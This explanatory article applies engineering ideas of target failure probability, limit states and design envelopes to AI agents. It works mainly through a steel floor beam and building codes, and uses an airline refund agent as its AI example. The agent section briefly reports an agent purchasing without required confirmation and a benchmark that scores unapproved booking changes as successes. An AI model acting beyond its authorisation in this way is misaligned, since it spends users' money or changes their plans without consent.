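# Target failure probabilities and design envelopes for AI agents

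## What are a target failure probability and a design envelope?

A target failure probability is the highest chance of failure that a standard or an operator accepts for a class of structures or systems over a stated amount of use. A design envelope is the set of conditions under which the system should stay below that probability. Both ideas come from engineering. In *Target Reliability*, for example, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that publishes a model code for engineers, proposes a yearly failure probability of about one in 100,000 for an ordinary office building. AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as changing a booking or paying out a refund. Their makers have not agreed on such a target. Whether they could have one depends on a few concepts that can be explained using a single floor beam.

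### One floor beam

Galambos (1981), in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, worked through the example of a steel beam under an office floor while American engineers were rebuilding their steel code around probabilities. The beam's supports are 28 feet (8.5 metres) apart, and the next beam is 32 feet away. It carries a dead load, the weight of the floor itself, of 57.5 pounds per square foot. It also carries a live load, the weight of everything people bring in, which the code sets at 50 pounds per square foot (about 2.4 kilonewtons per square metre). Galambos reduces the live load to 30 pounds per square foot for this beam because a large area is seldom full everywhere at once.

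The real load will differ from both numbers. JCSS's *Live Load* separates the furniture and equipment that stay in a room for years from short-lived loads, such as a crowded event or furniture stacked up during remodelling. In an average office, the lasting load is 0.5 kilonewtons per square metre, about a fifth of the code figure, and it changes roughly every five years. Short-lived loads occur about three times a year and last one to three days, though the committee concedes that data on them are scarce. A designer therefore knows the usual range of loads on such floors but cannot know the heaviest load this floor will carry.

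The beam's strength is uncertain too. It depends on the shape of the steel section and on the stress at which the steel yields, meaning that it begins to stretch for good. In the data that Galambos used, the average yield stress lies about 5 percent above the specified value, with a scatter of 10 percent (the standard deviation as a share of the average). Small deviations in the rolled shape add a scatter of 5 percent. The theory that converts shape and yield stress into bending strength adds another 7, judging by 41 laboratory tests. Together they give

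$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 percent. Galambos admits to "a certain element of judgment" in these values, but later figures are close to his. For mostly European steel, JCSS's *Static Properties of Structural Steel (Rolled Sections)* gives a scatter in yield strength of 7 percent, and American and Canadian figures run about half as high again. Some of the scatter has a commercial origin. When steel fails the tests for a higher grade, a mill may relabel it as a lower one, and the lower grade then mixes two populations of steel.

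On average, the beam that Galambos selects under the new rules is about one and three-quarter times as strong as its load requires, but a weak beam can still meet a heavy load. The load also has a scatter of 11 percent. If strength and load both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the load exceeds the strength in a few cases in ten thousand over a 50-year life. A heavier section would make failure less likely, but no section would rule it out.

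This figure is the beam's failure probability. Bruce Ellingwood, who led the matching work on the American load standard, defines failure in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* as the resistance $R$ being less than the load effect $Q$, so the failure probability is $P(R < Q)$. Codes usually express it through a reliability index, which rises as the probability falls, and designers see it only as safety factors on load and strength. Ellingwood treats designs with a failure probability above the target as unacceptably unsafe and those below it as needlessly expensive.

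### What counts as failure

A limit state is the condition at which a structure stops meeting a stated requirement. Engineers count going past it as a failure, even if nothing collapses.

JCSS's *Principles of limit state design* sorts limit states into two groups. Ultimate limit states concern the most a structure can bear. A structure reaches one when, for example, a beam ruptures, a column buckles or a wall overturns. Serviceability limit states concern normal use. For example, a floor might sag until the doors jam, or shake when people walk across it.

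Engineers accept failure probabilities for serviceability limit states that are orders of magnitude higher than for ultimate limit states. For ultimate limit states, the JCSS proposes yearly targets between one in 1,000 and one in a million, depending on the consequences of failure and the cost of extra safety. For serviceability limit states that leave lasting damage, the range is one in 10 to one in 100. The JCSS defines serviceability failures as ones that don't kill or injure anyone, so the choice of target is mostly about money, and beyond some point more steel costs more than the repairs it would save. Failures at ultimate limit states can kill people. When the US National Bureau of Standards (1980) published the load criteria that Ellingwood, Galambos and two colleagues had developed, it limited them to ultimate limit states because such standards exist to protect the public from physical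 harm.

Whether the damage lasts also affects what engineers count as a failure. A crack stays until someone repairs it, so the first one is a failure. A vibration stops when the crowd leaves, so the designer may count the first occurrence as a failure, or only vibration that lasts too long or occurs more often than an agreed limit.

### How much use, and under what conditions

A failure probability such as one in 100,000 means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which failures are counted. For buildings, exposure is usually measured in structure-years. A chance of one in 100,000 a year adds up to at most one in 2,000 over 50 years, the same order of magnitude as the result for the beam. For other systems, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on what the system does.

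The beam's failure probability is also valid only while the floor is used as an office. In the JCSS data, storage areas carry 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre on average, well above the 2.4 that the code sets for this floor. If a tenant fills the rooms with archive boxes, the calculated probability no longer applies, even if the beam holds.

The design envelope records such assumptions. The JCSS asks designers to consider normal use, temporary conditions such as building work, and exceptional conditions such as a fire, each with its own hazards and limit states. The envelope can therefore include a severe event, provided that designers anticipated it and designed for it. Makers of automated vehicles call the envelope the operational design domain.

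### An agent that issues refunds

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through tools, accounts or machines. An airline's customer-service agent that can issue refunds and change bookings is a convenient example because researchers have been testing simulated versions since 2024.

A customer types a request. The language model processes it together with the airline's rules and the conversation so far, and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a short command that ordinary software carries out on the booking database. The software returns the result to the model, which produces the next reply or call, and this repeats until the matter is settled. In the version of the test in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), the agent has fourteen tools. Six change something, by making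 or canceling a booking, altering its flights, passengers or baggage, or sending the customer a certificate. Seven look things up or do arithmetic, and one passes the customer to a human.

An agent of this sort can fail in several ways, some much worse than others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on refund and booking tasks and checked the transcripts for violations of rules on money, privacy, identity checks and unauthorised changes. These rules, together with plain wrong answers, suggest four limit states, listed here in rough order of severity.

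| Limit state | Example | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The agent describes a fare as refundable when it is not | Yes, if the correction arrives before the customer relies on the answer |
| Wrong refund | The agent pays back more than the customer paid | Usually, at some cost, because the payment leaves a record |
| Disclosure of personal data | The agent shows one customer another customer's details | No |
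| Unauthorised action | The agent cancels a trip that the customer wanted to keep | Only if seats remain |

These failures are only roughly in order of severity. On the ten-point scale that Rabanser and colleagues used, a wrong output scores between 1.5 and 3, an exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, and a destructive operation 8.5 or more. A wrong refund could get almost any score, depending on the sum, and financial errors were the most common violation across all the models. Wrong answers can also be expensive. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The comparison with buildings is also imperfect, since none of these failures would normally threaten a life. Even so, wrong answers and refunds mostly make the service worse, while data exposures and destructive operations can do irreversible harm, so an airline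 would have reason to accept far fewer of them.

Which limit state a test measures therefore matters. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a recent test that includes this kind of agent, has 50 scored reservation cases. A case counts as a success if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has told the customer every required fact. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but that judgment doesn't count toward the score. An agent that changed a booking without asking first would still receive full marks if the change happened to be right.

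The airline's policy is also the closest thing this agent has to a written design envelope. In the *τ²-Bench* version (Barres et al., 2025), the agent may book, modify and cancel flights and handle refunds and compensation. Before changing a booking, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must refuse requests that break the policy, and it must transfer the customer to a human if and only if the request is beyond what it can do. An operator will also assume that the database is up to date, the tools respond, and the customer is not an impostor, though these conditions are not instructions to the agent.

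Exposure is easier to settle because the conversation is a natural unit, but the choice of unit affects how rare a failure seems. If the agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and makes an unauthorised change in one out of 10,000, it makes one such change every ten days on average. An airline that adopted the office building's target of one in 100,000 a year would allow at most one failure in about 36 billion conversations.

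### Can the method carry over?

The refund agent works inside its operator's own systems, but other agents act through their users' accounts. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues give this incident as one of their reasons for studying reliability. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. A programmer can usually review a coding assistant's output before it takes effect, but nobody can do so when an agent spends money or cancels a flight unattended. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy.

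Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a clear definition of failure, a specified envelope and documented evidence. None of the three is settled for AI agents.

Defining failure may be harder than choosing a target probability for it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that failure is ambiguous for an agent, which can reach a correct result by an unsafe route or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule.

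A small test can't show that an agent meets a very low target failure probability. The airline part of one study used 26 tasks, because another team had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each model attempted each task five times to measure consistency, which gave 130 runs per model. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would almost certainly not appear in that many runs.

The operator may also find it hard to state the conditions. Agents that browse the web may encounter pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed, and the software around them keeps changing. The refund agent is an easier case because it has a short list of tools and one database, although its customers can still type whatever they like.

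## How do building codes set acceptable failure probabilities?

Building codes required safety margins long before anyone could estimate how likely a building was to fail. Around 1980, American engineers calculated how reliable accepted designs already were and took roughly that level as the target. A committee can also derive a target from costs or from a limit on the risk of death, but the American standard is still based largely on the 1980 figures.

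### Safety factors chosen by judgment

Until the 1960s, structural codes relied on allowable-stress design. A designer calculated the stress in each part of a structure under the code's loads and checked that it stayed below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material would yield or break. If the limit was 60 percent of the yield stress, for example, the safety factor was 5/3. In his NIST retrospective, Ellingwood calls this factor a value judgment based on past experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure it implied.

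The fraction depended on how variable engineers judged each material to be. In the 1980 National Bureau of Standards study, Ellingwood, Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell note that steel codes allowed 66 percent of the yield stress in common beams. Timber codes allowed only 20 to 25 percent of the strength of small, flawless samples. Ellingwood thinks this approach worked well as long as construction changed slowly and engineers had time to learn from experience.

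Even so, two buildings with the same safety factor could have very different chances of failure. Engineers can predict the weight of a roof far better than the weight of the snow on it. A heavy concrete roof carries mostly its own weight, so it is less likely to fail than a light one designed for the same snow and the same allowable stress.

The method could also be unsafe when one load offset another. The four authors give the example of a structure held upright against the wind by its own weight. At one edge of the base, the weight compresses the material by 400 pounds per square inch, and the design wind pulls on it with 500. The net tension is 100, half of the 200 the material can take, so the safety factor appears to be two. But if the wind load is 20 percent higher, the pull rises to 600 and the net tension reaches the limit of 200. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure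 of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

### The reliability index

A better measure has to include the scatter in strength and load as well as their averages. A member, such as a beam or column, fails when its strength $R$ is less than the load effect $Q$, that is, when the safety margin $Z = R - Q$ is negative. If $R$ and $Q$ are independent and normally distributed, then $Z$ is also normally distributed, with mean $\bar R - \bar Q$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}$. The variances add even though the load is subtracted, because uncertainty in either strength or load makes the margin more uncertain.

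The reliability index is the average margin divided by its standard deviation:

$$\beta = \frac{\bar R - \bar Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}}$$

The failure probability is then $P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

Suppose the strength averages 300 with a standard deviation of 30, and the load averages 150 with a standard deviation of 37.5. Then

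$$\beta = \frac{300 - 150}{\sqrt{30^2 + 37.5^2}} = \frac{150}{48.0} \approx 3.1,$$

and the failure probability is about 9 in 10,000. If the standard deviation of the load were only 15, β would be about 4.5 and the failure probability about 4 in a million. The average strength is twice the average load in both cases, so a safety factor of two means little on its own.

The failure probability also depends on the shape of the curves. If strength and load keep the averages and scatter of the first example but follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the probability is about 3 in 1,000, nearly four times as high. Engineers seldom have enough data to know the true shape, so the 1980 paper calls the result a "notional" probability, useful at best for comparing designs.

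Most real members involve more than two uncertain quantities, so the study used a more general definition of β. Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average, and β is the size of the smallest combined deviation that would make the member fail. In one example, the simple formula gave the same steel beam a β of 3.97 when the limit state was written in terms of strength and 4.28 when it was written in terms of stress. The general method gave 5.14, and its result doesn't depend on how the limit state is written.

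### Reading a target off existing buildings

By the late 1970s, several groups that write standards for particular materials were moving toward probability-based rules. Each might have set its own loads, which would have caused confusion in the design of any building that combined steel and concrete. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought his three coauthors to the National Bureau of Standards to develop one set of loads for all materials.

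They first estimated how reliable current designs were. For each type of member, they took a design that only just satisfied the existing code and used data on the real scatter in strength and load to calculate its β over 50 years. The values below are typical results.

| Member | Main load | β in existing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | Floor load | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | Snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam, bending | Floor load | 2.8 |
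| Concrete beam, shear | Floor load | 2.0 |
| Brick wall, inspected work | Floor load | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, uninspected work | Floor load | 4.7 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 |

Across all the designs, β ranged from 1.5 to more than 7, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 7 in 100 down to about one in a trillion.

The targets were then chosen from within this range. Many common beams and columns had a β between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The targets were 3.0 for gravity loads (the building's own weight plus its contents or snow), 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. These mean failure probabilities of about one in 740, one in 160 and one in 25 over 50 years. Engineers call this procedure code calibration.

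On these figures, a member is about 30 times as likely to fail under the earthquake combination as under gravity loads alone. Part of the gap for wind arose because old codes let designers raise the allowable stress by a third when wind was included, since the strongest wind and the fullest floor rarely occur together. The authors could have closed the gaps by raising the wind and earthquake loads, but they had several reasons not to. They suspected the difference was partly an artefact of simplified calculations, which ignore the load that cladding takes off the frame and the load that a weak member passes to its neighbours. Existing structures also seemed to be performing adequately. And they thought the whole profession should debate whether to raise the wind and earthquake levels, lower the gravity level or justify the difference.

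The JCSS makes an economic argument for such differences. When the scatter in a load or strength exceeds 40 percent of its average, as it often does for earthquakes, high reliability becomes prohibitively expensive, so the committee recommends a lower reliability target. In the 1980 data, the scatter was more than 100 percent for earthquake loads and 30 to 40 percent for wind loads.

Calibration assumes that accepted designs are safe enough. A good safety record supports this assumption for loads that buildings meet every year, but it is weaker evidence about severe earthquakes, which most buildings never experience. It also can't show whether a design is stronger than it needs to be. Amoroso, Jampole and Morgan point out in *Tornado Effects on Buildings* that calibration implies a building from 30 or 40 years ago should have roughly the same risk of structural failure as one that meets the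 current standard.

### Load and resistance factors

A designer with no statistics on steel or snow can't use a target β directly. The 1980 authors therefore translated their targets into a rule with fixed factors:

$$\phi R_n \ge \sum_i \gamma_i Q_i$$

Here $R_n$ is the nominal strength, which the designer calculates from the specified dimensions and material. The resistance factor $\phi$ is below one because the actual member may be weaker than calculated. Each $Q_i$ is the effect of a nominal load. Its load factor $\gamma_i$ is usually above one, and is higher for less predictable loads.

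To choose the load factors, the researchers calculated how strong each member would have to be to reach its target exactly, for many ratios of live to dead load. No fixed set of factors can match all these strengths, so they looked for the set with the smallest squared errors, giving more weight to common ratios. The best factor for dead load was about 1.1, but they doubted that the profession would accept such a low value and used 1.2. They also gave live load and snow the same factor, 1.6, to keep the rule simple.

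For an ordinary floor, the factored load is $1.2D + 1.6L$, where $D$ is the dead load and $L$ the live load. With wind load $W$, it is $1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L$. The factor on the live load drops to 0.5 because a floor is unlikely to carry its heaviest load during the worst storm. When the wind works against the building's weight, the designer checks $0.9D - 1.3W$, which counts only 90% of the dead load as holding the structure down. This check addresses the problem that engineers blamed for the Ferrybridge collapse.

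Galambos's office floor beam, for example, has a dead load of 57.5 pounds per square foot and a reduced live load of 30, so its factored load is

$$1.2 \times 57.5 + 1.6 \times 30 = 117.$$

With a resistance factor of 0.85, one of the paper's illustrative values, the beam needs a nominal strength of at least 117/0.85, or about 138 pounds per square foot. The old safety factor of 5/3 would have required 146 for the same loads. The new rule allows a slightly lighter beam, and the designer doesn't have to calculate a probability to apply it.

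The paper sets only the load factors. It leaves the resistance factors, and so the final choice of β, to the committees for steel, concrete and other materials. For a steel beam with equal dead and live loads, a resistance factor of 0.80 gives a β of 3.1, and 0.90 gives 2.5. The paper's own examples use higher targets for some parts, such as a β of 4 or more for welds and bolts, because a stronger connection costs little compared with the damage its failure can do. For concrete members that break without much warning, the target is 3.5 instead of 3.0.

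The new factors made reliability more consistent. In a representative set of steel beams under the old code, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 depending on the loads, compared with 2.5 to 3.0 in a similar set under the new factors. The American load standard adopted the new factors in 1982, and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) has published that standard as ASCE 7 since 1985. According to Ellingwood, standards bodies in Canada, Australia, Japan and Western Europe have since adopted similar load combinations.

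### Balancing cost against safety

A committee can also work out how much safety is worth paying for. Extra material, if the designer puts it in the right places, lowers the expected loss (the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability), but each addition tends to help less than the one before. The best target is the failure probability at which more strength would cost more than it saves.

Suppose an office building costs 10 million dollars to build and its failure would cost 30 million, not counting deaths. Strengthening the frame would cut the yearly failure probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. This would reduce the expected loss by 2,700 dollars a year, or 135,000 dollars over 50 years without discounting future savings. On economic grounds alone, the owner should strengthen the frame if the work costs less than 135,000 dollars.

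The JCSS used this type of analysis on simple example structures to produce its table of targets for ultimate limit states. All the values are for one year.

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β = 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | β = 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | β = 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
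| Small | β = 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β = 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | β = 4.7 (1 in a million) |

The columns depend on a ratio, which is the cost of building plus the direct cost of failure, divided by the cost of building. Consequences count as minor if the ratio is below about two, as with farm buildings and masts. Offices and apartment blocks have ratios between two and five, and the imaginary building above has a ratio of four. Hospitals, theatres and main bridges are between five and ten. If the ratio is above ten and the potential loss is also large in absolute terms, the committee recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the structure perhaps shouldn't exist.

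The rows show why identical buildings can warrant different targets. Strengthening a finished building usually costs far more than adding steel during design, so the committee recommends a lower target β for existing structures. It also lets designers lower β somewhat for structures with a service life under ten years.

The committee calls its values tentative. It also says they agree with calibration studies, so the table isn't a fully independent check on existing practice. The values apply to structures as designed and exclude failures from human error.

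### Limits based on risk to life

Cost optimisation becomes controversial when a failure can kill people, because the result depends on how the analyst prices a death. Liu, Yang and Frangopol (2021), in *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, warn that different pricing methods lead to inconsistent targets, and so to spending too much or too little on safety. They propose finding the most economical β without pricing deaths, separately finding the lowest β that meets a limit on the risk to life, and using the higher of the two as the target.

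Liu and colleagues consider three kinds of limit on the risk to life. One, an individual risk criterion, caps the yearly chance that any one person dies. If the cap is one in a million, and a collapse would kill a given occupant one time in ten, the building's yearly probability of collapse can be at most one in 100,000. Another, a societal risk criterion, depends on how many people could die together. It can require a theatre to be safer than a house even if each person inside runs the same risk.

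The third kind of limit, the marginal lifesaving cost principle, requires more safety as long as each life saved costs less than an agreed sum. Suppose that strengthening the imaginary office building costs 180,000 dollars and that its collapse would kill ten people. The strengthening prevents 0.045 deaths on average over 50 years, at a cost of 4 million dollars per life saved. The work fails the economic calculation because it saves only 135,000 dollars in property, but the principle would still require it if the agreed sum were more than 4 million dollars.

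The JCSS also discusses the cost per life saved and suggests comparing it with the figure for similar systems. The method still requires a value judgment, but expresses it as a number that people outside engineering can dispute.

### The current American targets

The 2022 edition of the American standard, ASCE 7-22, states its targets explicitly. It sorts buildings into four risk categories, and most homes, shops and factories are in Category II. The table gives the targets for failures that are not sudden and don't spread, under loads other than earthquakes. The β values are those used in *The 2020 National Snow Load Study*, by Bean, Maguire and colleagues, for the standard's new snow maps.

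| Risk category | Typical buildings | β over 50 years | Failures per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor storage and farm buildings | 2.5 | about 12 |
| II | Most homes, offices and factories | 3.0 | about 3 |
| III | Buildings where many people gather | 3.25 | about 1 |
| IV | Hospitals, fire stations and other essential buildings | 3.5 | about 0.5 |

For Category II, the standard raises β to 3.5 if a failure would be sudden or would spread, and to 4.0 if both are true.

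The yearly figures are the 50-year failure probabilities divided by 50. For a β of 3.0, the probability over 50 years is $\Phi(-3.0)$, or 0.00135, which gives 0.000027 a year, about 3 in 100,000. STRUCTURE magazine (2022) illustrates this rate with a hypothetical set of about 10,000 American communities, where snow overload should cause failures in about one community every three years.

β values should be compared over the same period. The JCSS recommends 4.2 for an ordinary office building, but that value is for one year, while the American target of 3.0 is for a longer period. Over one year, the two targets are much closer, at about one and three failures in 100,000. The JCSS value also relates to the structure as a whole or its dominant way of failing, while the American one is for the failure of any single member.

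For earthquakes, Amoroso and colleagues report that ASCE 7-22 aims for a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. That is about seven times the probability the standard accepts for a member failure in an ordinary building under other loads. The difference in safety is more than sevenfold, since a collapse is much worse than one overloaded beam.

The 1 percent accounts for uncertainty about both how strongly the ground will shake and whether the building will survive. According to the software company ideCAD's guide to the previous edition, ASCE 7-16, an ordinary building has a 10 percent chance of total or partial collapse in the strongest earthquake the code covers. The overall figure can be as low as 1 percent because most sites are unlikely to experience such shaking within 50 years.

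### From a target to a snow load

The snow maps in ASCE 7-22 convert a target failure probability into a load that a designer can look up. Earlier editions multiplied the 50-year snow load, which has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in any year, by the factor of 1.6 from the 1980 study. Ellingwood and his colleagues had derived that factor from average conditions at eight places, including Boston, Detroit and Omaha.

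A single factor can't produce the same reliability everywhere, because extreme snowfall varies more in some climates than in others. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with three standard distributions. The 100-year load is 36 percent higher than the 20-year load in the distribution with the thinnest upper tail, and 83 percent higher in the one with the heaviest. The tail is thin in Duluth, Minnesota, where snow builds up steadily through the winter, and heavy in Baltimore, where a few large storms cause most of the extreme loads.

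A later edition of the standard also reduced the share of the ground snow that designers had to assume on a roof. Bean and colleagues recount that Richard Bennett recalculated the reliability in 1988 and found β below 3.0 in every case. He recommended raising the snow load factor to 2.0, but the standard kept 1.6 for more than three decades. When Bean and colleagues used newer data on roof snow and steel strength, β reached 3.0 at only a handful of the weather stations they checked. The standard therefore probably fell short of its own target for snow for much of that time.

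*Reliability-based design snow loads* (Liel, DeBock and colleagues, 2017) took a different approach, mapping the ground snow load that each site in Colorado would need for a reliability index (β) of 3.0. Some sites needed more than the 50-year load and others less. Bean and colleagues later extended the approach to the rest of the United States, except Alaska and Hawaii.

The researchers started with 236 million daily observations from more than 65,000 places and kept nearly 8,000 stations with long, reliable records. At each station, they fitted a probability distribution to each year's heaviest snow load. They also modelled how much of the ground snow ends up on a roof. Their test case was a steel beam under the flat roof of a heated building, with a dead load of 15 pounds per square foot.

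The calculation for each station then ran as follows:

1. Choose a trial ground snow load.
2. Size the beam by the code's own rule for that load.
3. Simulate a million 50-year periods, each with a random maximum snow load, roof share, dead load and beam strength.
4. Count the periods in which the load exceeds the strength.
5. If there are more than 1,349 failures, the number that corresponds to a β of 3.0, raise the trial load and repeat.

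The resulting map already contains the safety margin, so the designer multiplies the snow load by 1.0. For Baltimore, STRUCTURE magazine reports a rise from 25 pounds per square foot, to which designers applied the factor of 1.6, to 60 with no further increase. Roofs carry 70 percent of the ground load in this calculation. The factored load on the test roof used to be

$$1.2 \times 15 + 1.6 \times 0.7 \times 25 = 46$$

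pounds per square foot, and it is now

$$1.2 \times 15 + 1.0 \times 0.7 \times 60 = 60,$$

an increase of 30 percent. In the two metal buildings that the magazine's authors priced, this added about 1 percent to the total cost. Baltimore County had in fact already set a higher minimum of its own. Across the country, the average factored snow load on flat roofs rose by only 5 percent, and in some places with regular snow, such as Minneapolis, loads may fall.

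The method has to extrapolate far beyond the data, since a β of 3.0 implies about one failure in 37,000 years, while the snow records cover less than 150 years and often less than 50. Two distributions that agree on the 50-year load can differ widely on the much rarer loads that determine the result. To limit this problem, Bean and colleagues smoothed the shape of the tail across neighbouring stations. They didn't include the uncertainty in the fitted distributions. Including it would have given a station with poor data a higher design load than a similar one with good data, and nobody could have told whether the snow or the lack of records was responsible. The even reliability strictly holds only for their test case, so other roofs may be somewhat more or less safe.

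### Revisions in progress

A 2023 supplement to the American standard raised the basis for flood design from the 100-year to the 500-year flood, according to Stormwater's *ASCE updates ASCE/SEI 7-22 standard to protect against 500-year flood events* (2023). The 2024 International Building Code, a model code for American states and cities, includes the new snow maps, according to BD+C's *Snow load design changes in ASCE/SEI 7-22* (2025).

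Europe is replacing all of its structural codes, the Eurocodes. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN (2026) listed an amended version of EN 1990-1, which sets out the basis of design for new structures. The German standards institute DIN (2026) announced a public comment period from August to October for a draft of a second amendment. Under the timetable of CEN/TC 250, the committee in charge, countries must publish the new codes by September 2027 and withdraw the old ones by 30 March 2028. Until then, the old codes remain the default in the United Kingdom, according to BSI, the British standards body. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists rules for assessing existing structures and stricter requirements for robustness among the main additions.

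## What do the codes' failure probabilities leave out?

The failure probabilities behind building codes cover ordinary variation, such as a weak beam under an unusually full floor. They hold only if the engineer calculated correctly, the contractor followed the drawings and future loads resemble past ones. In most real failures, one of these conditions was not met.

JCSS makes its targets conditional on quality assurance, which is supposed to prevent gross errors, meaning human mistakes in design, construction or use. The calculated probability is therefore notional, because it describes a structure free of such mistakes. It does not forecast how often real structures collapse.

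### Gross errors

In 2003, five balconies of a new apartment building in Maastricht collapsed and killed two people. Design changes had moved the supporting column toward the edge of the balcony slabs for appearance and made the lowest slab thinner to save money. The column ended up on a small concrete ridge without proper support. When cracks appeared, the builders added a steel support, but the ridge broke and the balconies fell. A reliability calculation for the original design would not have shown any of these problems.

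*Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, 2014) describes this case and compares 741 others from three Dutch collections. It attributes about 90 percent of failures to human error, though the share differs between the collections.

| Collection | Cases | Human error, where the type of cause is known |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a construction newspaper | 401 | 83% |
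| Arbitration awards | 151 | 93% |
| Confidential reports of mistakes | 189 | 100% |

The confidential scheme collects only mistakes, so 100 percent of its cases involve an error by definition. Arbitration cases start with a dispute, so they probably over-represent failures that somebody can be blamed for. The newspaper cases avoid both problems, although the researchers consider newspapers a less reliable source. More than four in five of the newspaper cases with a known cause still involved an error. Design and construction contributed about equally, and only about 15 percent of the newspaper cases had an unusual design.

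Other studies give similar results. Love (2011) cites 80 to 90 percent from Matousek and Schneider's 1976 study of 800 cases from insurance companies. Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, gives a range of 60 to 90 percent across studies. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017) examines more than 400 collapses, incidents and cases of serious damage over four centuries, and finds that gross error was the usual cause.

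### Calculated and observed failure rates

The available records don't show buildings collapsing far more often than the calculations imply. One might expect more collapses if errors cause nine failures in ten, because the total failure rate would then be about ten times the rate from ordinary variation alone.

*Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) compares 21 published calculations of failure probability with records of real collapses. The median calculated probability was about three times the observed collapse frequency. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) makes the same comparison for other structures.

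| Structure | Calculated failures per 100,000 a year | Observed collapses per 100,000 a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1.06 | 0.33 | 3.21 |
| Tunnels | 53 | 21.5 | 2.47 |
| Bridges | 20 | 11.7 | 1.71 |
| Retaining walls | 135 | 81.4 | 1.66 |
| Dams | 34.6 | 30.2 | 1.15 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.04 | 2.31 | 0.88 |

The two columns differ partly because they count different events. A calculated failure means one member has passed one limit state, which may do no lasting damage, while an observed collapse means all or part of a structure has come down.

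Terwel and colleagues add two reasons why so many errors cause so few deaths. Real structures are usually stronger than calculated, because loads shift to neighbouring members and materials exceed their specifications. Many structures also give warning. For example, large cracks in a concrete deck at the Bos en Lommer plaza in Amsterdam led to an evacuation. Investigators then found serious flaws, but the only losses were financial. In the newspaper cases, structural failures killed three Dutch residents in their homes in 17 years, or about one in 90 million people a year, though a single disaster could change that figure.

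Ren, by contrast, reports that many scholars find real structures less reliable than calculated and blame human error. The comparison for buildings is too weak to settle the disagreement. The calculated probabilities range from one in ten to one in ten billion billion a year, and Proske and Schmid warn that their sample doesn't represent the building stock. Three of the 21 calculations include human error. The observed figure for buildings omits earthquakes and floods, which Proske and Schmid think would raise it by a factor of 3 to 20.

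Hidden strength seems to offset much of the effect of errors in countries with well-trained builders, but it may not do so elsewhere. Proske and Schmid found high collapse rates in several developing countries, and other researchers often blame collapses there on human error and lack of training. If they are right, a safety concept that excludes human error has limited value in those countries.

### The shape of the tail

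The calculated probability is also uncertain for structures without mistakes, because it depends on extreme loads and strengths that engineers have rarely observed. The member in the earlier example, with an average strength of 300 and an average load of 150, is nearly four times as likely to fail if strength and load follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale) instead of normal ones.

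With $V_R = 0.10$ and $V_Q = 0.25$ as the standard deviations divided by the averages, the lognormal reliability index is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\bar R}{\bar Q}\sqrt{\dfrac{1+V_Q^2}{1+V_R^2}}\right)}{\sqrt{\ln\left[(1+V_R^2)(1+V_Q^2)\right]}} = \frac{0.718}{0.266} \approx 2.7,$$

compared with 3.1 under normal distributions, and the failure probability is about 34 in 10,000 instead of 9.

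Engineers could hardly tell from a few decades of load records which assumption is right, because the two distributions differ most at very high loads, for which there is almost no data. The chance that the load exceeds 180 is 21 percent under the normal distribution and 19 percent under the lognormal. The chance that it exceeds 300, twice the average, is about 3 in 100,000 under the normal and 165 in 100,000 under the lognormal, or about fifty times as high.

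JCSS's *Reliability* standardises the distributions. Engineers should depart from the standard types only in special situations, and then test their choice against representative data. This makes calculations by different engineers comparable, but the resulting probability depends partly on a convention.

### From one member to a whole structure

The American targets for loads other than earthquakes apply to single members, but the people inside a building care whether the whole structure stands. The structure's failure probability depends on those of its members and on how the members work together.

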